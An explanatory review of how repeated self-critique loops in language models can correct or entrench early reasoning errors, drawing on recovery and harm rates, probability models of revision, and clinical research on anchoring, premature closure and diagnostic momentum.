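# How repeated self-critique corrects or entrenches early errors in AI reasoning

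## What a self-critique loop is, and what it means to entrench an error

A self-critique loop is a procedure in which a language model, a program that writes text in response to a written prompt, drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it, for one or more rounds. The loop is appealing because its simplest form requires only more prompts. Like people rereading their own work, models sometimes catch their errors this way. At other times an error survives every round and ends up with a stronger defence than it had in the first draft.

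A physician who settles on a diagnosis early may stop looking for others. Medical researchers call versions of this mistake anchoring, premature closure, diagnostic momentum, and confirmation bias. Whether these terms also fit AI depends on how the self-critique loop works and what counts as an entrenched error.

### The parts of the loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote the loop down as a short algorithm. One model does all the work under three prompts. Under the drafting prompt it reads the question x and writes a first answer, y₀. Under the critique prompt it reads x and y₀ and writes feedback, fb₀. A stopping rule then either ends the loop, in which case the current draft is the final answer, or sends the material on to the revision prompt, under which the model writes y₁. Then the critique prompt comes round again. The general form of the revision step is

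yₜ₊₁ = M(p ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ)

where M is the model, p is the revision prompt and ‖ means joining texts end to end.

The model has no memory of earlier rounds except the text in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues kept every earlier draft and critique in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. This also keeps a wrong first draft there, along with any praise for it in the critiques.

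Suppose a model is asked for the original price of a shirt that costs 80 after a 20% discount. It treats undoing a 20% cut as adding 20% back, and answers 80 × 1.2 = 96. The whole loop runs in one conversation, so the model can see the earlier rounds when it critiques its answer. In the first round, it recomputes 80 × 1.2, gets 96 and finds no error. In the second, it repeats the multiplication. By the third, the conversation contains two favourable reviews, and the model calls the answer "confirmed twice".

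The model multiplied correctly, but the shop took 20% off the original price, not off 80. The original price P therefore satisfies 0.8 × P = 80, so P is 100. Substituting the answer back would have exposed the error, since 96 × 0.8 is 76.8 and the sale price is 80. Asking what the 20% is a share of would also have exposed it. Neither check needs harder arithmetic than the model had already done.

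The errors a critique catches depend a good deal on its instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had the model answer, review its answer, and then answer again using the review. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, dropped the separate critique for some tasks and had the model revisit the question and its answer in a single step. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), which concerns International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the critic is told to verify each step and not to solve anything. Such a critic could catch the shirt error if the draft spelled out the bad step ("to undo a 20% cut, add 20%"). If the draft contains only "80 × 1.2 = 96", a critic that never goes back to the problem has only a correct multiplication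 to check.

Stopping rules also vary. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds, or stopped when the feedback indicated that the draft was good enough. Relying on the feedback is risky if the critic tends to approve wrong answers. On their maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong.

Requiring several approvals can help less than one might hope. *VeriMath* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes mathematics exam questions for Vietnamese schools and accepts a draft only after it passes verification three times in a row. The system produced accepted drafts for 47 of 50 requests per run, but teachers who reviewed the items blind, under a strict standard of classroom readiness, accepted at most 56.8% of them. The teachers mostly found the mathematics accurate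 and often objected to things like formatting or missing solution steps, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is not a count of false approvals.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) offers a reason to expect this when the passes come from one verifier. It treats the passes as a series of gates and gives each wrong answer its own probability of getting through any one of them. When the model is prone both to make an error and to overlook it, that probability is close to one, and extra gates add almost nothing. For example, a critique that only redoes 80 × 1.2 will get 96 every time.

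### Where new information comes in

Huang and colleagues distinguished intrinsic self-correction from external feedback, and most of the later literature uses the same distinction. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model revises its answer with no new information from outside. External feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as a test result, a tool's output, a new finding or another model's answer. Revision is intrinsic if the model only rereads its work on the shirt, but the model has external feedback if someone gives it the original price tag or runs its answer through a program that applies the discount.

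Substituting 96 back into the problem is intrinsic when the model does it unaided, because the figure 76.8 follows from what the model already had. A loop can therefore add a new check without adding new information. This at least partly answers an old question about self-correction: if the model can find the right answer, why did it not give it the first time? *VeriHarness* (2026) lists some ways a model can catch its own errors with its parameters unchanged. Once it has a finished answer, it can concentrate on testing one claim, and it can compare several attempts to find disagreements that no single attempt would reveal. Stav and colleagues add that some answers are far easier to check than to find. The shirt problem is a mild example, since checking a proposed price takes one multiplication and doesn't require working out which amount the percentage applies to.

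Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call the main difficulty of self-critique circularity: a critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the same errors, and introspection can't fill a gap in the model's knowledge. For example, a model that did not know what "discount" meant would have to look it up, because another round of critique would not supply the definition.

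External information can also enter a loop without being obvious, usually through the rule for when to stop. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier successes had depended on researchers using the correct answers to make that decision. On the shirt problem, such a loop would continue after an answer of 96 and stop as soon as it reached 100, so a model that began with 100 would never have the chance to change it to a wrong answer. The model gets this outside help even if it writes all of the critique itself.

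Loops in practical use often rely on outside checks. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) classifies fifty loops from a public catalogue and finds that half rely mainly on deterministic checks, while 22% rely mainly on a model as judge. Intrinsic self-correction is what remains when there is no test to run, as with many questions people ask a model.

### The four outcomes of a revision

When a model revises an answer, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, which is a harmful flip. A wrong answer can become right, which is a recovery, or stay wrong, which is a persistent error. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counts all four outcomes for 29 models whose weights are public. The tallies include one for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like the shirt problem, and one for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

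| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong (harmful flip) | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right (recovery) | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong (persistent error) | 708 | 227 |

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that revision repairs, and it comes to 35% in both columns. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that revision spoils: 19.1% for the smaller model and 5.4% for the larger. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 percentage points of accuracy and the larger one lost 1.1. The difference lies in where they started. Zhang writes the change in accuracy over one revision as

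change = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

where A is the initial accuracy. The smaller model began with about 17% of its answers right and had little to lose. The larger began with about 89% right, so a small harm rate acted on a very large pool. (Over many rounds the sums become more involved, and probability models of repeated revision take them up.)

The fourth row needs careful reading because it combines different outcomes. A model that moves from 96 to 64, by taking another 20% off instead of adding it, is still wrong, but it has abandoned its first answer. Huang and colleagues therefore separate answers that did not change from wrong answers that changed into other wrong answers. The critique procedure can also keep answers from changing. In one of Zhang's runs, with the model OLMo-3-7B, none of 1,319 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That run required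 a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE, and 432 of the 1,301 KEEPs were recorded by default, without an explicit decision by the model. An observer who saw only the accuracy before and after might have attributed the result to the model's reluctance to change its answers.

### Too hard, or entrenched?

Suppose the model answers 96 when the correct answer is 100, and still answers 96 after three rounds of critique. Perhaps it cannot solve this kind of problem and would also answer 96 on a fresh attempt, without seeing its earlier answer. Or perhaps it would often get 100 on a fresh attempt, but seeing 96 in its prompt keeps it from doing so. The error is entrenched only in the second case, where having already given the wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it again than it would be on a fresh attempt.

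An error that persists looks the same whether the loop entrenched it or the problem is hard for the model, so inspecting the loop alone can't settle which happened. Comparing revisions with fresh attempts can distinguish the two. In an invented example, a model first answers 96 in a hundred runs, when the correct answer is 100. In every run, it revises that answer and, separately, starts afresh. If 40 fresh attempts reach 100 but only 15 revisions do, the earlier answer prevented 25 recoveries, which is entrenchment. If fresh attempts and revisions each reach 100 five times, the problem is simply hard for this model. If 60 revisions reach 100 but only 40 fresh attempts do, seeing the draft helped, even though 40 errors persisted through revision.

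Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that a test of intrinsic self-correction should start from the best first answer the model can give. For a fair comparison, the fresh attempt should also be the best the model can give. If the critique prompt includes the advice "substitute your answer back", the prompt for the fresh attempt should include it too. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the draft.

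Two existing experiments come close to this design, but each differs from it in one respect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models for the latitude of a city, then asked again with the first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". When the answer is hidden and no advice is given, any change of answer comes from random variation in sampling and small differences in the prompt, so that condition serves as a baseline. But their measure counts every change of answer, whether the first answer was right or wrong, so it shows how strongly models keep their first answers in general, not how strongly they keep wrong ones.

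*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared solving a problem from scratch with solving it after reading a wrong draft. The comparison looks only at wrong answers, as the definition of entrenchment requires. In the main tests, however, the drafts came from a fixed set of strong models and not always from the model under test, so those results show the influence of a wrong draft regardless of which model wrote it. A separate experiment fed a model its own previous output round after round.

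A model may accept its own error because of a blind spot rather than because it wrote the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models judging answers to questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. They judged each answer in a fresh context that didn't identify its author, so commitment to an earlier answer is unlikely to explain the result. More likely, whatever made an error plausible when the model wrote it made it plausible again when the model judged it. Such errors will persist through the loop, and a fresh attempt may well repeat them, but they are not entrenched by the definition used here.

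### Four terms from medicine

The hypothesis below matches each clinical term to one part of the loop where an answer might become entrenched.

Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first piece of information or the first answer. In *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, Mandell describes a man with a history of alcoholic pancreatitis who now has a penetrating ulcer. His doctors stick to the diagnosis of pancreatitis even though his enzyme levels are normal and he hasn't drunk alcohol for years. In the loop, the likely anchor is the first draft, which every later prompt contains.

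Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support an answer one already holds. In a self-critique loop, it would affect the critique step by influencing which check the model chooses. For example, redoing 80 × 1.2 can only confirm 96, whereas substituting 96 back into the problem could have shown that it was wrong.

Premature closure means accepting an early answer, and no longer considering others, before the evidence is in. *Clarifying the muddle* (Amoretti and Lalumera, 2026) cites the motto "when the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops". In a self-critique loop, the counterpart would be the stopping rule, or a critique that considers no price except 96.

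*Selected Biases* (2023), a teaching sheet from UPMC, a Pittsburgh medical centre, uses the term "diagnostic momentum" for a diagnosis gaining acceptance as it passes from one clinician to the next without new evidence. Mandell describes how electronic records contribute to this, as a diagnosis first recorded as "probable" spreads through later notes and becomes "increasingly entrenched as correct". The running transcript of a self-critique loop could entrench an error in the same way, for example by describing an early answer as "confirmed twice".

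These medical terms fit a self-critique loop only loosely in places. Mandell's anchored doctors ignore new findings, but an intrinsic loop receives none. Momentum in a hospital passes between people, who could in principle disagree, while in the loop a model passes text to itself. The definition of premature closure also changes when it is applied to models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) defines it as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, and tests for it partly by removing the correct option from multiple-choice questions to see whether the model still picks one. The shirt problem would not meet this definition, because it contains all the information needed to solve it.

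Anchoring and confirmation bias are hard to tell apart from outside, even in people. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, place anchoring in the first weighting of information and confirmation bias in the later search and evaluation, and note that both leave a doctor holding to an initial impression. They fault a study of patient-suggested diagnoses for not recording what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion. A fresh attempt, with the first answer deleted from the prompt, supplies much the same baseline for a model. This baseline is far easier to obtain for a model than for physicians, who can't be made to forget a first answer.

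Amoretti and Lalumera also warn against treating every such bias as a defect, since a shortcut can be reliable in the right setting. Likewise, a tendency to keep the first answer in a self-critique loop preserves right answers as well as wrong ones, so it may be worth having in a model whose first answers are right 89% of the time.

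## Clinical studies of early diagnoses that are not reconsidered

Clinical researchers usually compare doctors who received a misleading cue with doctors who did not. These comparisons show fairly well that such cues can produce wrong diagnoses, but it is much harder to establish whether the doctors stopped thinking too soon or gave the cue about as much weight as they should have.

### A distracting finding, early or late

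Researchers have mostly inferred premature closure from its results, such as a doctor's incomplete list of the patient's problems. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe it directly by timing how long people kept reading. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates twelve short written cases, based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Some versions contained a salient distractor, a detail that points strongly to a different disease. In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer with cirrhosis has a history of heavy drinking, an irregular liver and spider-like blood vessels on his chest. The distractor is an operation he had for prostate cancer five years ago, and the researchers counted "recurrent prostate cancer" as a distractor-related error.

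Each student diagnosed twelve different cases: four with no distracting finding, four with one at the beginning and four with one at the end. The software showed the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens and recorded how long students spent on each. Students should spend less time on the rest of a case if a distracting finding makes them settle on a diagnosis early, and more time if it makes them weigh two diagnoses.

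| Average per case | No distracting finding | At the end | At the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1 = right, 0.5 = partly right) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Distractor-related errors | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |

A distracting finding in either position significantly lowered accuracy and increased distractor-related errors. Students read significantly faster when the finding came at the beginning, by about eight seconds over a 150-word case. The difference was largest on the physical examination screen, where they spent 0.410 seconds per word instead of 0.486. This is roughly consistent with premature closure, since an early finding has already had its effect by the time students reach that screen.

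The most important comparison for premature closure is between early and late distracting findings, because only the order of the information changes. The evidence from this comparison is weak. Neither accuracy nor distractor-related errors differed significantly between the two positions. Reading time with late findings was halfway between the times with early findings and with no distracting finding, and did not differ significantly from the latter. However, Al Essa and colleagues report no direct test of early against late reading times, and one result can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably from each other.

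The instructions also asked students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as quickly as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and told them that "the first impression is often correct". This comes close to recommending premature closure, and Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that it may have amplified the effect. They add that confirmation bias could also have shortened the reading, if students read on mainly to verify a diagnosis they already favoured.

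### Would a perfect reasoner have shifted too?

Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a reply in the same journal, objects that to the student, the distracting finding is just another fact about the patient, and that a rational reasoner changes their mind in response to facts. Norman imagines giving the cases to a system that applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. That system would also raise the probability of another disease if a detail fit it.

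Some invented numbers illustrate this argument. Suppose one reader knows the signs of cirrhosis well, and the rest of the lawyer's case leads her to favour cirrhosis over recurrent cancer by 20 to 1. If the old operation counts 5 to 1 in favour of cancer, her odds fall to 4 to 1 and she still answers cirrhosis. A student who recognises only some of the signs might start at 2 to 1 for cirrhosis. The same detail takes him to 5 to 2 in favour of cancer, and he gets the case wrong. Both have updated correctly on what they know. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, reading about the operation first or last would not change either reader's final odds.

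Norman's argument can therefore explain why accuracy fell and distractor-related errors rose without assuming any bias. He reports confirming the pattern by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case. Norman concedes that his argument doesn't explain the difference between early and late distractors, though he considers that difference small. It also doesn't explain the reading times. He describes faster reading as an effect of distracting findings in general, but Al Essa and colleagues found it significant only for early ones. Using all the data gives a reader no reason to read the physical examination faster because of where an earlier detail appeared.

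A reader who is short of time might have such a reason, since skimming the rest could be sensible once one diagnosis seems far ahead. But then the dispute is over whether the reader had a good rule for when to stop, which is the question premature closure already raises. This experiment's specific evidence for premature closure is the eight seconds, which came from students who had been instructed to hurry.

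### Missing knowledge

Al Essa and colleagues attribute premature closure to a doctor's confidence in an early, wrong diagnosis, and they think doctors are susceptible when they don't know which findings distinguish similar-looking diseases. They do not blame a habit of thought either. They cite earlier experiments by members of their group in which physicians with enough of this knowledge showed no effect of bias. The invented reader with odds of 20 to 1 would be such a physician. The students' average score of only 0.27 with nothing to distract them is consistent with this explanation, but the experiment did not measure what each student knew about each disease.

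In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who specialise in adult medicine, from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, or nearly six per case. System problems, such as poor communication or inefficient processes, contributed in 65% of cases and cognitive problems in 74%. Premature closure was the most common cause, while faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

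The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because internists know much more than preclinical students. Reviewers can also often tell from a chart that a doctor never considered a disease, but less easily whether the doctor knew which finding would have pointed to it.

A collection of errors also can't show how often doctors stop early and are right. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) gives some idea. Two assessors watched recordings of 70 simulated emergencies, each led by a doctor in the first year after medical school. They judged premature closure to be present in 55 sessions, and the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 sessions had both. One of the two questionnaire items for premature closure was whether the doctor had failed to consider a thorough list of possible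 diagnoses. A doctor who immediately recognised low blood sugar in a fasting diabetic, one of the four scenarios, could easily be marked down on that item. Anchoring, however, which the assessors found in 75.7% of sessions, was associated with slower diagnosis.

### Anchoring or confirmation bias?

According to Martínez and Martínez, anchoring is hard to tell from confirmation bias partly because of the cues that researchers use. A classic anchor can be as meaningless as a random number and still pull people's estimates towards it. But a distracting finding or a suggested diagnosis brings a particular disease to mind, which gives the doctor a hypothesis to confirm. If the doctor then gets the case wrong, either bias could be responsible.

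They propose an experiment that independently varies whether the cue is meaningful or neutral (such as "you are the 47th patient today") and whether doctors state their own hypotheses before or after hearing it. If a neutral cue still changed the diagnosis, that would indicate anchoring, because the cue contains nothing to confirm. They also recommend recording which questions doctors ask and which tests they order. Ordering only tests that could support the favoured disease would suggest confirmation bias. Al Essa and colleagues' students did not choose questions or tests, and their reading times are ambiguous. According to Martínez and Martínez, even a long deliberation that leaves the diagnosis unchanged may be an effort to justify it, so slower reading would not have ruled out bias.

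In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), participants chose what to ask as they examined a mannequin, voiced by a physician, that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient said that his family doctor had sent him in urgently and, depending on the group, had given no diagnosis, diagnosed a heart attack, or diagnosed a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Among 156 medical students, 92% of those who heard no diagnosis and 94% of those who heard the right one identified the heart attack. Only 27% of those who heard "pulmonary embolism" did so, and 60% diagnosed an embolism. Among 44 physicians, accuracy was 95% without a diagnosis and 65% with the wrong one.

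The students who heard the wrong diagnosis had five minutes instead of four, to give them time to test it, but they asked no more questions than the students who heard no diagnosis (a median of seven in both groups). Only a median of one question was about embolism, so they seem to have accepted the diagnosis without looking for much support. The physicians who heard it asked a median of three questions about embolism. They were also more likely than physicians who hadn't heard it to measure D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting (52% against 17%), and to examine the patient's legs (35% against 5%). This could be confirmation bias, but a doctor trying to rule out an embolism would do the same things.

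Meyer and colleagues also partly tested whether students kept the wrong diagnosis because they lacked knowledge. Among students who heard the wrong diagnosis, those who overcame it and those who didn't scored similarly on a questionnaire about emergencies, including the symptoms of a heart attack. Students who knew that a symptom was typical were no more likely to ask about it. This is some evidence against missing knowledge as the cause, but the questionnaire asked for typical symptoms, not for what distinguishes a heart attack from an embolism.

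Wrong labels don't always do this much damage. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, analysed the answers of 39 medical interns to six fictional referral letters. Average accuracy was 0.46 with no suggested diagnosis, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one. Neither these differences nor those in confidence and time were significant. The suggestions did narrow the interns' thinking, though. They listed an average of 1.42 possible diagnoses after a wrong suggestion and 1.85 after none.

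The results may differ because the letters supplied the findings, whereas Meyer and colleagues' participants had to ask for them. A wrong label may do most harm when it influences which evidence the doctor collects. The small sample may also explain the difference, since Staal and colleagues' results varied widely from case to case. In one case, 73% of interns were right after a wrong suggestion and 31% after no suggestion.

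### A triage note about heart failure

Studies of real patients are scarcer. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025), a review of the literature on critical care inside and outside hospitals, found 16 relevant articles, nine of them primary research.

The largest test of anchoring in this section, *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), used records of 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism. A triage nurse recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and 4.1% of these notes mentioned heart failure.

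After adjusting for differences between patients, Ly and colleagues found that doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% of other visits. When the note mentioned heart failure, the embolism tests that doctors did order came 15.5 minutes later on average. Doctors also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often in these visits (78.0%, compared with 71.1% in the others). The analysis in effect compared visits to the same doctor, so differences in caution between doctors are unlikely to explain the result.

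This study partly answers Norman's objection. All the patients had heart failure, whether or not the note mentioned it, so doctors could learn little from the mention that was not already in the record. The mention did not predict embolism either. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed embolism in 1.2% of patients whose notes mentioned heart failure and 1.1% of those whose notes did not, a difference well within chance. If the mention carried no information about embolism, a Bayesian doctor would have had no reason to test less.

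Doctors seem to have found some of these embolisms only after the emergency visit. They diagnosed an embolism during the visit in 0.08% of visits with the mention and 0.23% of those without. Given the 30-day figures, they caught about one embolism in fifteen during visits with the mention, compared with one in five during visits without it. But only about 4,400 visits had the mention, so the lower figure is based on a handful of patients. The difference in testing is based on hundreds and is much more reliable.

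Ly and colleagues could not rule out other explanations. Patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart failure was acting up, in which case the doctor was influenced by the patient rather than the nurse's note. The nurse may also have known things about the patient that were not in the records. The 30-day comparison depends on the assumption that a missed embolism keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it. Even if anchoring is the right explanation, the researchers expect it to account for only a small part of delayed diagnosis overall.

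### Does a diagnosis gain acceptance as it travels?

Diagnostic momentum requires more than a mistake by one doctor. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) describes how it could build up when a patient moves to a ward. Emergency doctors have to treat patients under provisional diagnoses. If they hand over a diagnosis of "gastritis" without mentioning that a heart attack remains possible, the ward team receives it as a conclusion, with no list of alternatives.

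The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a subtler version of this problem. An emergency doctor who has ruled out a perforated organ and a ruptured aorta in a patient with abdominal pain may feel certain, but only about what the patient does not have. A ward doctor who mistakes this for certainty about the diagnosis strengthens the claim without learning anything new about the patient.

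These are illustrations, and there is much less evidence from measurement. A direct measurement would record each successive clinician's confidence in the diagnosis and compare it with the confidence of clinicians who saw the same evidence without the earlier diagnosis. Meyer and colleagues' trial includes this comparison, but it covers only a single handoff from one doctor to another.

Two studies of Michigan hospitals use continued antibiotic treatment as a proxy for doctors' continued belief in a diagnosis. *Overdiagnosis of urinary tract infection linked to overdiagnosis of pneumonia* examines patients at 46 hospitals who received antibiotics in the emergency department for an infection they probably did not have. On the third day in hospital, 81.8% of those misdiagnosed with a urinary tract infection were still on antibiotics, as were 89.9% of those misdiagnosed with pneumonia. In *Diagnostic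 Momentum in Hospitalized Patients With Pneumonia and UTI*, Malani, Gupta and colleagues counted patients at 68 hospitals who received at least three days of antibiotics and found similar proportions, 82.1% for urinary tract infection and 90.1% for pneumonia. They found no specific programme for controlling antibiotic use that was associated with lower proportions.

Those high percentages measure how often treatment continued, not whether anyone became surer of the diagnosis. A ward team that reconsidered the diagnosis but finished the course out of caution would count the same as one that never reconsidered it. Malani and colleagues found that treatment continued more often in patients with sepsis or an altered mental state, for whom wrongly stopping antibiotics could be especially dangerous. That pattern is at least as consistent with caution as with unthinking acceptance of the diagnosis.

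Hospital doctors do drop early diagnoses. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, summarises a study of 118 veterans' hospitals in which 36% of patients initially diagnosed with pneumonia no longer had that diagnosis at discharge. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* followed 515 patients at a Swiss hospital and found that the emergency and discharge diagnoses differed in only 10.1% of cases. Neither figure measures diagnostic momentum, because a diagnosis that is unchanged at discharge may have been right all along or may never have been re-examined.

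### From doctors to models

Some of the conditions that make doctors vulnerable to bias have no close equivalent in a self-critique loop. Martínez and Martínez list time pressure, interruptions and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen bias in real clinics. A model does not tire between the first round and the fourth. A limit on how much the model may write, or a prompt to answer quickly, is roughly comparable to time pressure. A prompt could also include the statement that first impressions are often correct, as Al Essa and colleagues' instructions to the students did.

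Reading time is a poor measure for a standard language model, which spends about the same computation on each word of its prompt and so can't skim the physical examination as a hurried student can. The model can write less before answering, so Staal and colleagues' count of the diagnoses each intern considered is easier to adapt than seconds per word, as is a record of which checks the reasoner chose. Like Prakash and colleagues' ratings, though, these measures would also flag a model that stopped early because it was right.

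The knowledge explanation applies to models with little change, but Norman's defence of the students applies less well to an intrinsic loop. The lawyer's operation was a fact about the patient, whereas a model's first answer comes from the question it has already read and adds no new fact about the problem. The draft may still deserve some weight, because it can contain useful work that a fresh attempt would have to repeat. But if a model treats its answer as further support for that same answer in each round, it is counting the same evidence again. The nearest clinical parallel is the triage note in Ly and colleagues' study, which repeated a diagnosis the patients already had but was still associated with less testing for the alternative.

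Unlike an intrinsic loop, doctors can also seek new evidence. Of the 23 physicians whom Meyer and colleagues misled with a wrong label, 21 either named the heart attack or ordered an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would probably have revealed it. The label lowered their accuracy, but most of those who missed the diagnosis still ordered the test that could correct them.

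## Probability models of repeated revision

A self-critique loop without external feedback gets no new evidence to check its answers against. Its accuracy can change only when revision corrects wrong answers or spoils right ones, and simple probability models can predict the effect over many rounds.

### Why a strong model has more to lose

By Zhang's formula, one revision changes an initial accuracy A by (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate. Suppose revision corrects 20% of wrong answers (the recovery rate) and makes 5% of right answers wrong (the harm rate). A model that starts with 70 right answers out of 100 gains 6 (20% of 30) and loses 3.5 (5% of 70), so its accuracy rises to 72.5%. A model that starts with 90 gains 2 and loses 4.5, so its accuracy falls to 87.5%.

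Setting the change in accuracy to zero shows that revision breaks even when accuracy equals the recovery rate divided by the sum of the recovery and harm rates. Here that is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. For a given recovery rate, the break-even harm rate falls as accuracy rises. At 95% accuracy, even if revision repairs half of all errors, a harm rate above about 2.6% means that revision lowers accuracy overall.

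Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, fit this pattern. Self-correction by five models lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. Starting accuracy may not explain all of the difference, because the recovery and harm rates may also have varied between the three levels.

A strong model may also have a lower recovery rate. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, which lie in how they set up a problem rather than in the arithmetic. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of errors by DeepSeek, a stronger model. If the hypothesis is right, a strong model's harm rate must be even lower for revision not to reduce its accuracy.

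### The same loop, many times

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extended the calculation to many rounds. They assumed that the recovery rate r and the harm rate h stay the same from round to round. The right answers after round t are then the ones the model kept plus the ones it recovered:

Aₜ = (1 − h) × Aₜ₋₁ + r × (1 − Aₜ₋₁)

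To see where this leads, look for an accuracy L that another round leaves unchanged. At that accuracy, revision spoils as many answers as it recovers, so h × L = r × (1 − L), which gives

L = r / (r + h)

This is the break-even accuracy again. Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives Aₜ − L = (1 − r − h) × (Aₜ₋₁ − L). Every round therefore multiplies the distance from L by the same factor, and after t rounds

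Aₜ = L + (1 − r − h)ᵗ × (A₀ − L)

If the model keeps 95% of right answers and recovers 20% of wrong ones in each round, L is 80% and the factor is 0.75. Over three rounds, accuracy that starts at 70% rises to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.8%, while accuracy that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%, 85.6% and 84.2%. After ten rounds, both are within 0.6 percentage points of L. L is therefore an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only when accuracy starts below it.

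Answers can keep changing while accuracy stays at 80%. In each round, four of every 100 answers change from right to wrong and four change from wrong to right. Some errors also persist by chance, even without entrenchment. A wrong answer with a 20% chance of being corrected in each round has about an 11% chance of staying wrong for ten rounds in a row.

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured both rates from a single revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They did this for some combinations of eight models and eight datasets, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. The formula also implies that final accuracy doesn't depend on initial accuracy. To test this, they gave Llama3-8B-Instruct sets of starting answers that ranged from all wrong to all right, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. Wrong first answers therefore had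 no lasting effect on accuracy in those loops. Entrenchment could still have taken another form, because seeing any wrong answer might lower the recovery rate and therefore the limit.

The limit also depends on the prompt. When the critique prompt was "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell towards a limit below its starting point. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to prompts that make a model give up right answers. If the harm rate were zero, the limit would be 100% for any recovery rate above zero. They simulated this case by ending revision as soon as an answer was right, which requires an answer key.

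In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same probability model to predict a reasoning model's final accuracy on five maths benchmarks, with an average error of 2.88%. The error was at most 0.1% on three benchmarks, so it must have averaged about 7% on the other two. They also tried to estimate the rates for each question, but the estimates were too unstable, so they used averages for each dataset instead, which can hide large differences between questions.

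### Why a falling recovery rate does not prove entrenchment

Suppose a model has given 100 wrong answers. Fifty of them recover with probability 0.4 in each round, and the other fifty never recover. Ignoring harmful flips, the expected numbers are:

| Round | Wrong before the round | Of these, able to recover | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 12 | 15% |
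| 3 | 68 | 18 | 7.2 | 10.6% |

The recovery rate nearly halves by the third round because recoverable answers are corrected and leave the group, so unrecoverable ones make up more of what remains. No individual answer has become more entrenched, because each remaining recoverable answer still has a 0.4 chance of being corrected and the others never had any.

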